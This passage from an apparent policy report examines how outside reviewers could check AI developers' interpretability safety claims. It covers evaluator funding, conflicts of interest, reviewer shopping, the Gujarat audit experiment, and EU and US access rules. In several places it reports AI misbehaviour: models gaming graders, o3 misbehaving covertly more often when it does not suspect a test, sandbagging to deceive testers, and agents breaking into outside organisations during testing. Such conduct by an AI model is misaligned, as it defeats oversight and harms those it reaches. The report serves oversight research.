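3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings (back-checks).
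4. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some plants in the old system. There, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit, often by giving a figure just below it. Under the new arrangement, such false reports were 80% less likely. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties, cut their emissions.

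Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. The researchers also found the improvement when they compared the same firm's reports under the two arrangements. The same auditors reported more truthfully under different terms, which is encouraging for AI because few other reviewers are available.

The plants got all four parts together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. There is weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, a plant could bribe the auditor it was assigned. If plants still chose their auditors, those with a reputation for leniency would still win business, even with back-checks. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of doing the work.

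The Gujarat researchers caution that their results may not apply to other industries, and reviews of AI differ from the Gujarat audits in two ways. A second team can check an auditor's report by measuring the same smokestack, but no comparable measurement shows whether a "deception" feature tracks deception. The Gujarat regulator could also cut off water and electricity to a plant that submitted no audit, whereas most of the reviews described so far depended on the developer's agreement.

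### How evaluators are funded

METR takes no money from AI companies. It lists foundations, wealthy individuals and the UK's AISI among its donors, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. METR's head, Barnes, once wrote in a fundraising appeal that it was open to gifts from developers' employees, other than senior decision-makers, as long as those gifts made up less than half of its funding. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it now cannot accept any donation made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies.

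Apollo Research, by contrast, generally asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market price, because it wants evaluation to become a normal, well-established industry (*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, 2025). It refuses payment that depends on the outcome and accepts no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company do not take part in evaluating it. These rules protect the result of a single contract, but they cannot remove the hope of getting the next one, which gave auditors in Gujarat one reason to be lenient.

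AVERI helped test Gemini in an enclave, but it is mainly a think tank that promotes audits. By January 2026 it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that no donor provides a majority of its funding. Its donors include current and former employees of frontier AI companies, none of them executives, and an insurance company that sees audits as a way to check compliance with its own standards. Insurers may want rigorous audits because they pay when something goes wrong, but this one also has a commercial interest in making audits common.

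| Organisation | Source of funds | What developers provide |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations and a small government contract | Free use of models, access for reviews |
| Apollo Research | Fees from the parties it works for | Fees when they are the client, access for reviews |
| AVERI | Donations, some from developers' non-executive staff | Offers of free model use from five companies |
| AISI and CAISSI | Governments | Voluntary access to unreleased models |

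None of these organisations can inspect a closed model without the developer's permission, whoever pays its staff. Barnes mentions that several developers also give METR free access for general research, so a broken relationship could disrupt that work as well as its reviews. While preparing its May 2026 report on four companies, METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between them on capabilities or safety, though a customer or regulator might have wanted those comparisons.

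Moving METR's funding into a central pool would therefore solve a problem it mostly doesn't have. METR would benefit much more from a guarantee that it would keep its access even if it wrote a critical report. A pool would help Apollo considerably, because the company under review would no longer decide whether Apollo got paid.

Government institutes also have ties to private evaluators. AISI funds METR and works with it, so when the two agree, their conclusions are not fully independent.

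### A small field with many connections

METR's website lists fewer than 30 technical staff, whose work ranges from measuring models' abilities to investigating incidents. Very few people who could check an interpretability claim have worked on the internals of a closed frontier model, and those who have probably did so for a developer or with its permission.

The interpretability field is small. Kantamneni, who led *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a sceptical study of feature dictionaries, later co-wrote Anthropic's paper on natural language autoencoders. Engels, the study's second author, now appears to work at METR. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, who explained why deception detectors are hard to evaluate, work at Google DeepMind. A developer looking for a well-informed critic of its methods might find that the best candidates work for it or for a competitor.

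Kahn reports that few people have the mix of technical and governance knowledge that AI auditing requires, and that the companies they would audit often hire them away with large offers. Barnes calls recruitment the main limit on METR's growth and says METR must compete with those companies for staff. Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI before co-founding AVERI.

Critics see these connections as a form of capture. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, maps the links between AI companies, their investors, charities and the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. He finds that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund the charities that support evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. One METR board member was previously METR's chief operating officer and an adviser to Transluce. Brundage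 and colleagues list the same person as a co-author affiliated with the insurer that donates to AVERI.

Much of this money comes from people connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and whose members have long worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Curi (2026) notes in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have been attacked for these ties. Donors might prefer reassuring results if they own shares in AI companies, or alarming ones if they fear a catastrophe. The connections alone don't establish which pressure is stronger, or whether either has changed a finding.

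Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, which can withdraw any authority METR has. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some developers' staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest, and Gyges thinks METR might have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic under the same standard.

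#### What the evaluators' own rules cover

AVERI staff helped write AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, which Brundage calls an early "bronze standard". Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, notes that it covers evaluation staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation, but not those who recently did or soon will. The journal PNAS, by comparison, counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper.

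He gives three examples. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on METR's report about four companies, including OpenAI. The report's checklist does not mention his recent job at OpenAI. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated one of OpenAI's models. One of the METR evaluators who studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research was discussing a job with Anthropic, although the checklist correctly recorded that nobody on the team worked there.

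Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own assessment, so METR seems to have disclosed more than the checklist required. It is harder to judge whether the talks affected the result, partly because it is unclear which result Anthropic would have preferred. Very fast progress is worrying for safety but attractive to investors, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

An evaluator can also have a conflict of interest if a competitor of the developer it reviews has invested in it. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, an interpretability company, in April 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still owns shares, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose them but does not automatically rule out the work. Bak-Coleman notes that the announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Few outside organisations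 specialise in interpretability, so OpenAI might have to choose between a reviewer that a rival has invested in and one with less experience.

### What close ties make possible

METR defends hiring from the industry by saying it could not otherwise understand developers' arguments. Barnes writes that these arguments are becoming more complex and depend increasingly on details of how developers train their models. A reviewer who has never trained a feature dictionary may not know to ask how many versions the developer discarded, or why it examined one layer instead of another.

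Long collaboration can also produce findings a company might not welcome. Apollo Research worked with OpenAI on training meant to prevent models from scheming, and on how awareness of tests affects their behaviour. They found that, as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favour satisfying a grader over doing what the user or OpenAI's leadership wants. An outsider with access only to the finished model could not have followed that change through training. But Apollo will now assess a company whose safety methods it has helped to study, and an assessor may find it harder to criticise methods it has worked on.

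METR's relationship with Anthropic is some evidence against the fear that criticism ends access. METR found serious weaknesses in two of the company's risk reports in early 2026, and Anthropic gave it much more access in October. But the public cannot know about reviews that never began. METR also acknowledges that wanting to be invited back influences its reports, and the public cannot tell how much milder this makes them.

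Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. In their own study, though, audit firms reported more accurately under the new terms even while they kept other plants as ordinary paying clients. AI evaluators may therefore be able to keep experts with industry ties, as long as the developer no longer chooses the reviewers or decides what happens to critical ones.

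### Choosing a lenient reviewer

OpenAI chose all four organisations in its pilot. Anthropic chose METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early discussions with several other organisations. Anthropic's published criteria require evaluators to have expertise and be independent, meaning they should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. The criteria are reasonable, but Anthropic also decides who meets them.

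A developer could get a favourable review this way even if every reviewer were honest. Suppose a weak safety argument has a 30% chance of convincing any one reviewer. A developer who consults three reviewers privately and names only one who agrees would succeed with probability

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66,

or about two times in three, if the reviewers judge independently. Interpretability evidence leaves a lot of room for this, since experts disagree about what features mean. A public register of every review, with an entry made before the work starts, would help to prevent it. METR had something similar when Anthropic let it announce that a review was under way.

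Duflo and colleagues cite similar evidence from credit ratings. One study compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by bond issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

### Testing the remedies against the shortage of reviewers

The January 2026 paper on frontier AI audits by Brundage and colleagues proposes that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that people wait before moving between developers and auditors. It also proposes standard terms of engagement, to make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor. It calls for an accreditation programme, an overseer of the auditors, and urgent work on making auditors less dependent on payment from the companies they audit. Its many co-authors include staff from METR, Apollo and Transluce, some of whom would have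 to follow these rules themselves.

#### Pooled fees and random assignment

A fee pool like Gujarat's would not need to be very large. AVERI's budget is about $464,000 per staff member per year ($13 million / 28 staff-years). At that rate, 40 reviewers would cost about $19 million a year, which the largest developers could easily fund together. But AVERI does research and policy work, so this figure may leave out much of the computing power that interpretability reviews need. The fee must also be high enough to keep experts from leaving for a developer. In Gujarat, the market price did not cover the cost of the measurements.

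Random assignment can work with few reviewers. If only three teams are qualified and one is lenient, a developer with a free choice can pick the lenient team every time, while a random draw selects it a third of the time. A team would no longer get more work by being lenient. But the three teams would review the same companies repeatedly and could become close to them anyway. Conflicts of interest would also shrink the pool. For example, if Anthropic still has its stake in Goodfire, Goodfire could not fairly review Anthropic.

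The developer must also accept whichever team the draw selects, which is the harder condition. Under a voluntary system, a company could end the arrangement when it disliked the result. A draw also prevents a developer from choosing whom to trust with its secrets, which makes the enclaves described earlier more useful.

#### Back-checks

Back-checks take more skilled labour, but perhaps less than expected, because the second team repeats only a sample. If an auditor in Gujarat falsified five separate readings, there was about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) that a back-check would cover at least one. For AI, a second team could rerun a fifth of the reviewer's measurements on the model's internals. University groups could do this without competing for the main contracts, just as Gujarat's engineering colleges did back-checks but never audited the plants in the trial.

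Paying for agreement with the back-check would be riskier. A feature's numerical value should be the same both times, but two competent researchers may honestly disagree about its meaning. A bonus for matching the other team would encourage both teams to give the conventional answer. Auditing games, which have a known right answer, would be a fairer basis for bonuses.

#### Cooling-off periods

The effect of a waiting period on staffing depends on how widely it applies. Suppose evaluators employ 40 qualified reviewers who each stay four years, so ten join every year, and half of the newcomers come in equal numbers from four developers. The table shows how many reviewers would have to recuse themselves from a review of any one developer.

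| Waiting period | Former staff may not review their old employer | Former staff may not review any developer |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 2.5 of 40 on average (6%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| Four years | 5 of 40 on average (12.5%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |

The narrow rule is practical even at four years. The wide rule could end many interpretability reviews, but it guards against conflicts of interest. For example, a former OpenAI employee who still owns shares might gain from a harsh report on Anthropic. Bak-Coleman mentions a compromise from American heart specialists' medical guidelines, under which a panel member with ties to a competing company can join the discussion but cannot vote on recommendations relevant to those ties. An AI review could similarly let a rival's former employees explain the methods while others decide the conclusion.

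Waiting periods for people leaving evaluators are harder to introduce. They would have covered the METR evaluator's job talks with Anthropic, but they would make the work less attractive to researchers who might want to join a developer later. Evaluators could pay staff during the wait, but the same money would then fund fewer working reviewers. OpenAI's protocol for embedded assessments includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, so at least one developer accepts the principle.

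#### Accreditation and an overseer

Brundage and colleagues want accreditation to have several tiers and endorsements for particular skills. A certificate in interpretability would help clients recognise competent reviewers, especially if candidates had to pass a blind test. But certificates do little to prevent dishonesty if nobody checks the work afterwards. Gujarat certified its auditors and could withdraw their licences, and more than a quarter of audits still contained false passes.

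The proposed overseer would follow the model of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit that Congress created after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s to inspect the auditors of American companies. The AI version would need government approval for its standards and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Brundage adds in his post on AVERI's launch that the overseer could offer higher pay than the government to attract skilled staff.

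An overseer's staff would come from the same small pool as the reviewers. The overseer could need fewer of them if it mainly checked whether reviewers had disclosed conflicts of interest, registered each engagement and chosen their own tests. A few experts could then repeat a sample of the measurements. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditing organisations that lack particular skills subcontract or form consortia. Brundage told Kahn that a team might combine people from an audit firm, a cybersecurity company, an AI safety nonprofit and a university. Such a team might need only one or two interpretability specialists, but its opinion about a feature would then depend almost entirely on them.

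### Whether independence would change public trust

Brundage and colleagues expect rigorous audits to give even strong sceptics of AI companies justified confidence. Bak-Coleman doubts that the public will trust evaluators with such close links to the industry, and asks how people would react to similar links between oil companies and environmental inspectors. The Gujarat experiment cannot settle these predictions about public opinion, because it measured how accurate audits were and how much plants polluted, not whether people living nearby believed the reports.

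In its conflict policy, METR asks staff to imagine publishing every detail of a possible conflict and to consider whether a reasonable outsider would then have "materially less trust in the assessment". METR currently answers this question itself, but researchers could put it to the public. A survey could show all respondents the same review of an interpretability claim, tell only half of them about the reviewer's funding, former employers and job talks, and compare how many in each group believe the conclusion.

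Other groups could read that the developer had chosen the reviewer, or that an independent body had picked the reviewer at random and paid them from a common fund. If about half of readers initially believed the claim, detecting a change of 5 percentage points in that share would take roughly 1,600 people per group. Some of the claims should be false, because a label that also made people believe false claims would only make them easier to mislead.

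## Laws and standards on reviewers' access to model internals

Almost every review described so far depended on the developer's consent. But in August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to order a company to open its model for inspection, including its weights if necessary. By early December the Commission had sent companies questions but, as far as is publicly known, had not demanded access to a model. California and New York also have laws on advanced AI, but these mostly require companies to publish documents.

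### What the EU Code of Practice offers evaluators

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as large cyberattacks or people losing control of a model. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out one way to meet this duty. Independent experts prepared the Code, and signing it is voluntary. The Commission's web page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on access. Meta is not on the list, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

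The chapter has different rules for three groups of testers.

| | Company's own evaluation team (Appendix 3.4) | Outside evaluators, full risk assessment (Appendix 3.5) | Outside evaluators, after release (Measure 3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internals | Activations, gradients and raw output scores, "as appropriate" | The same list, by reference to Appendix 3.4 | None listed |
| Chain of thought | As appropriate | As appropriate | Yes, if the model has one |
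| Version with the fewest safeguards | As appropriate | As appropriate | Yes |
| Information | System prompt, relevant training data, test sets, past results | The same | None listed |
| Time | At least 20 business days for most risks | The same | No period given |

Appendix 3.5 entitles outside evaluators to "adequate" access in line with Appendix 3.4 but doesn't list what that includes, and readers disagree about what it requires. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) interprets the two appendices together to mean that outside evaluators should get activations and gradients. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, describes the access listed in Appendix 3.4 as being for in-house evaluators. Charnock and colleagues think a company can meet the minimum with black-box access, as long as it includes the chain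 of thought and a version of the model with few safeguards.

The cross-reference supports the Future of Life Institute's view that the list covers outsiders. But the words "adequate" and "as appropriate" let the company make the first decision, so Charnock and colleagues may be right about how little it can offer. The best argument for giving outside evaluators access to activations comes from Appendix 3.2, which requires evaluations to minimise the risk that the model deceives its testers, for instance by sandbagging. A developer that cites an inactive "deception" feature as evidence of safety would struggle to explain why outside evaluators don't need activations. The Code's examples of evaluation methods include benchmarks, simulations and attempts to break a model's safeguards, but not interpretability. These examples are not meant to be a complete list.

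#### Two ways to do without outside evaluators

A company can skip the outside evaluation if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The new model must not score more than trivially higher on relevant benchmarks, and the company must know of no change in its abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it compared Claude Opus 5 with Fable 5, though that doesn't show that the company used this exception. A developer could cite interpretability findings to argue that a model's tendencies had not changed, and so avoid an evaluation by outsiders who might have checked those findings.

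The other exception applies when a company looks for qualified evaluators early, for example through a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and fails to appoint any. The company must then allow for the additional uncertainty in its own risk assessment. Companies might often qualify for this exception because so few people can review interpretability evidence.

#### What the AI Office and the public receive

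Signatories must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time they release a model. They can redact it only where national security law requires them to. The report must describe how the company ran each evaluation and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each. It must also describe the access that internal and outside evaluators had, so the AI Office can see whether outsiders got less.

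Five text samples would be little help in checking a claim about a feature. A comparable rule for interpretability would require randomly chosen features, with texts that do and don't activate them. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but the Code mentions only inputs and outputs.

Companies publish a summary of the Model Report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Outside evaluators can publish their own findings, and the rules are most explicit for those who test a model after its release. A company cannot delay these testers' publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, except in unusual cases, and it cannot retaliate against them. This would rule out a veto like the one Anthropic held over METR's reviews, but these testers have no stated right to activations. Evaluators in the full risk assessment might get activations, but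 the Code provides only that they should keep control over publishing their findings, within their confidentiality obligations.

### The Commission's power to inspect a model

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model itself, without relying on the Code, when it wants to investigate a systemic risk or when a company has supplied too little information to judge compliance. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. The Act's wording leaves open whether this access includes the model's internals.

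The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) settles most of that question. Under its detailed rules, access may include the weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability "to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". It may also include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The word "activations" does not appear in the regulation, but activations are part of a running model's state, and steering modifies that state. EU law now in effect includes Bucknall and Trager's distinction between inspecting and modifying activations.

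In the purchasing example, the Commission's experts could therefore measure the "deception" feature and steer the model themselves. They could also order the company to switch off any logging that would reveal their tests. Such an order would protect the test material without the special hardware that Google and its partners used, but the experts would have to trust the company to obey it.

Access to the feature dictionary is less certain. A developer might argue that the dictionary is not part of the model, because it is a separate network trained to study the model. The reference to employees' access would probably defeat that argument if the developer's own researchers use the dictionary. Without the dictionary, the experts could still train probes on the activations, but they could not check the number the developer had reported.

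The Commission chooses the experts and decides what access it needs, limited to what is appropriate for the evaluation. It must consider whether the experts had contracts with any AI provider in the previous 12 months, but a contract does not automatically disqualify them. The company can object to an expert if it gives reasons, but it cannot pick a replacement.

The public gains much less from these rules. The experts have to keep business secrets confidential, and the regulation doesn't require anyone to publish the results of an evaluation. If the Commission starts proceedings that could lead to a fine, it can require a company to justify each claim of secrecy and provide a non-confidential description of every redaction. The Commission can also disclose information against a company's wishes if an overriding interest justifies it. No comparable outside authority could overrule Anthropic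 when it redacted METR's report on research acceleration.

### From questions to investigations

The enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the AI Office's first formal requests to 24 August. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, but the Commission did not name the companies.

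The questions became more pressing that summer after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

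On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information", so the law's strongest provision for an interpretability reviewer appears to be untested.

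The AI Act may also have a large gap because it exempts research. Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers doubt that the Act covers them. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Whether the Act covers such tests matters for interpretability claims because companies often base these claims on model versions they never release. Many of the analyses in the Mythos Preview card, for example, used earlier versions of the model. If the exemption covers those versions, the Commission's experts could inspect the released model but not the versions used for the published findings.

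### American laws and bills

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model. The report must state how far third-party evaluators were involved, but developers don't have to use any, and the law gives evaluators no right to examine a model's internals. Its provisions on model weights concern protecting them from theft. Developers can redact trade secrets from what they publish if they describe what kind of information they removed and why.

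New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, similarly requires companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In both states, a company could cite an inactive feature in its published documents without letting anyone outside check it.

Members of Congress have put forward three stronger proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December 2026. The news site Transformer describes them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

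| Proposal | Sponsor or status | Distinctive provision |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan, revised bill | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside AI companies |

Only the SAFE AI Act would place evaluators inside companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Working inside a company does not by itself give evaluators access to activations or weights. METR's team has had employee-like access at Anthropic since October, but its published lists of evidence still do not mention activations. Congress could make this access explicit by borrowing the EU regulation's wording on inspecting and modifying a model's state. Requiring approval before release, as in the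 MONITOR Act, would give the government another form of leverage, because a company that refused to share its evidence might not get permission to sell the model.

Apollo Research suggests that government purchasing could also give reviewers access to model internals. Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026 could support standard evaluations of AI models that agencies buy for high-stakes uses. An agency could then make access to activations a condition of the contract. This would not require a new licensing system, but it would cover only companies that seek government contracts.

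### Where interpretability reviews fall on the two scales

Neither the EU Code nor the American laws specify exactly what access a reviewer should get, so researchers have proposed scales of access. Charnock and colleagues define three levels, each including everything in the one below it.

1. At level 1, evaluators can query the model, read its chain of thought, test versions with fewer safeguards and switch off safety filters. They get basic information about training and safeguards, and at least 20 business days.
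2. Level 2 adds further training on the evaluator's own data, the probabilities of possible next words, control over how the model picks them, and the scores of safety filters.
3. Level 3 adds full access to activations and gradients, more flexible forms of training, detailed information about training data, complete internal evaluation reports and more time.

Charnock and colleagues match the levels to three standards in the Code: best practice, the state of the art, and methods more innovative than the state of the art. They think developers could offer level 2 immediately. In January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access to a closed model.

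A review of the silent-feature claim fits awkwardly into this scheme. Charnock and colleagues count reading a model's activations as grey-box access, but they list activations only at level 3, not at level 2. A reviewer who needs only one feature's value on a few hundred texts might therefore have to ask for the highest level. Steering clearly belongs at level 3. They designed the levels for tests of dangerous abilities, where a reviewer can learn a lot from outputs. For a claim about internals, it would make more sense to start with the signals the claim depends on.

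Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which measure trust in the company instead of access. AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of one system, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the leading companies. It requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a review of company-wide risks.

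The table gives a rough placement of four possible reviews on both scales.

| Review of the silent-feature claim | Access level | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Read the complete internal report | Level 3 for information, level 1 or less for the model | AAL-1 at most |
| Measure the feature on the reviewer's own texts | Between levels 2 and 3 | AAL-1 |
| Measure, steer and retrain at the company's offices | Level 3 | AAL-1, or part of an AAL-2 audit |
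| Run the same tests in an enclave on another company's cloud | Level 3 | Part of an AAL-2 audit, with less trust needed in the computation |

The first row describes most of METR's reviews of risk reports. The last two rows show why deep access does not guarantee high assurance. A reviewer could steer the model freely for a month and still have to trust the company that it was the right model. A review of one claim also cannot reach AAL-2 on its own, because that level covers the whole company.

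Brundage and colleagues add that auditors should be able to choose their own measures and criteria instead of just validating the company's. This condition matters for every row, and an auditor limited to the developer's "deception" feature could not meet it at any access level.

### Access parity and embedded evaluators

Apollo Research and AVERI propose that if a company's own evaluators relied on a certain kind of access, its outside evaluators should get something functionally equivalent. The company could refuse only by showing that the access is unnecessary or that an alternative would serve equally well. Apollo also asks that outside evaluators get at least the model's activations and, if the company has built a steerable version of the model for its own tests, access to that version.

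Apollo's main argument is that ordinary tests are unreliable when models can tell they are being evaluated. In its work with OpenAI, researchers edited the written reasoning of the model o3. Removing passages in which o3 suspected a test raised its rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. This experiment requires the ability to edit the model's reasoning, which ordinary access does not allow. The method works only for awareness that a model puts into words, so studying awareness it doesn't express still requires access to activations.

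A parity rule suits interpretability claims well because it ties the reviewer's access to the developer's evidence. A developer that reported that a feature was inactive would have to provide the dictionary and a way to record activations, and one that reported steering results would have to let the reviewer steer the model. The rule would not require a company that made no interpretability claims to give reviewers access to its model's internals, though Apollo's separate minimum would.

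But parity also subjects reviewers to the limits of the company's own work. If its researchers looked at one layer and never searched the training data, an outsider with equal access might be restricted in the same way. AISI's sandbagging game and the hidden-motive games suggest that auditors often most need the ability to train the model further and access to its training data. A company might also become less willing to build or report internal tests if it had to share them. Parity works better as a minimum than as a full definition of the access a reviewer should get.

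The EU already has most of the legal basis for giving outside reviewers access to model internals. Its Code of Practice refers to the same list of access types for internal and outside evaluators, and companies must describe both groups' access to the AI Office. Apollo wants official guidelines to define "state of the art" access under Appendix 3.5 of the Code. Such guidelines could add access to activations to that standard, which Charnock and colleagues now equate with level 2 access.

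The AI Office is also considering closer contact with companies. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of the most advanced models. OpenAI's hosting of outside evaluators is a voluntary version of this. Its dispute with Apollo shows that official rules would need to state which models and stages of training an embedded evaluator can examine, whether that includes activations, and who decides when the evaluator and the company disagree.

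### Objections to mandatory access

Outside assessment was arguably the most contentious part of the Code while experts were drafting it, according to interface, a European think tank that supported the measure. Industry groups argued that the AI Act lets companies choose between internal and external testing, and that the proposed access went far beyond current practice. The final Code kept outside evaluation, but with the two exceptions.

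#### Trade secrets and security

Companies fear that reviewers will leak their methods or help someone steal a model. Under the Code, outside evaluators must have security procedures and agree to protect confidential information, and companies can run background checks on anyone who might get access to unreleased weights. The Code's security measures also include secure enclaves, so a company that has already installed them could use them for reviews too.

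These answers are fairly convincing about theft, but they leave the public relying on the reviewer's word. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and in some cases to regulators, and a redacted version to everyone else. That would at least let a second group check the reviewer's reasoning, provided the regulator has staff who understand it.

The Code also encourages companies to limit how much data can leave the systems that hold their models. A limit that is too strict would weaken the review, as it would with exports from an enclave.

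#### Release delays

Twenty business days, or four weeks, is a long time in a field where companies release new models every few weeks. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had at most a week, and suggest standard terms and a dedicated contact person to shorten negotiations.

Four weeks is not excessive for this work. Three reviewers working eight hours a day would have 480 hours, twice what AISI's blue team spent on five much smaller problems without finishing. Companies could avoid much of the delay by giving reviewers the dictionary and an early version of the model during development. Reviewers could then test the labels before the final version existed and repeat only their most important measurements on it.

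#### Whether interpretability is ready to serve as legal evidence

The objection that interpretability methods are immature is harder to answer. The Code requires evaluations to be valid, reproducible and applicable outside the test setting. Many feature dictionaries would have trouble meeting at least one of these requirements, since labels can be wrong and a second training run can produce different features. In defending outside assessment, interface cites products such as syringes and boilers. An inspector knows how much pressure a boiler must withstand, but nobody has set a comparable requirement for a "deception" feature. Brundage and colleagues themselves say that auditing needs meaningful standards to audit against. Seth and Sankarapu's proposed pilot tries to set such standards through thresholds, but these are too weak to have much legal force.

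This is a good reason not to make companies pass an interpretability test before they can release a model, but it does little to justify denying reviewers access. Companies already cite evidence from model internals in their safety arguments, and regulators need some way to find out if that evidence is unreliable.

The proof a regulator needs depends on what it wants to do. The Commission could reasonably treat an active "deception" feature as grounds for asking more questions or inspecting the model, but a fine would need much stronger evidence. The company would have at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings, and its own experts could argue that the feature responded to stories about lying rather than to deception by the model. The Commission would then have to defend the label with tests on near misses, steering experiments and comparisons with random directions, or rely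 on other evidence of what the model did.
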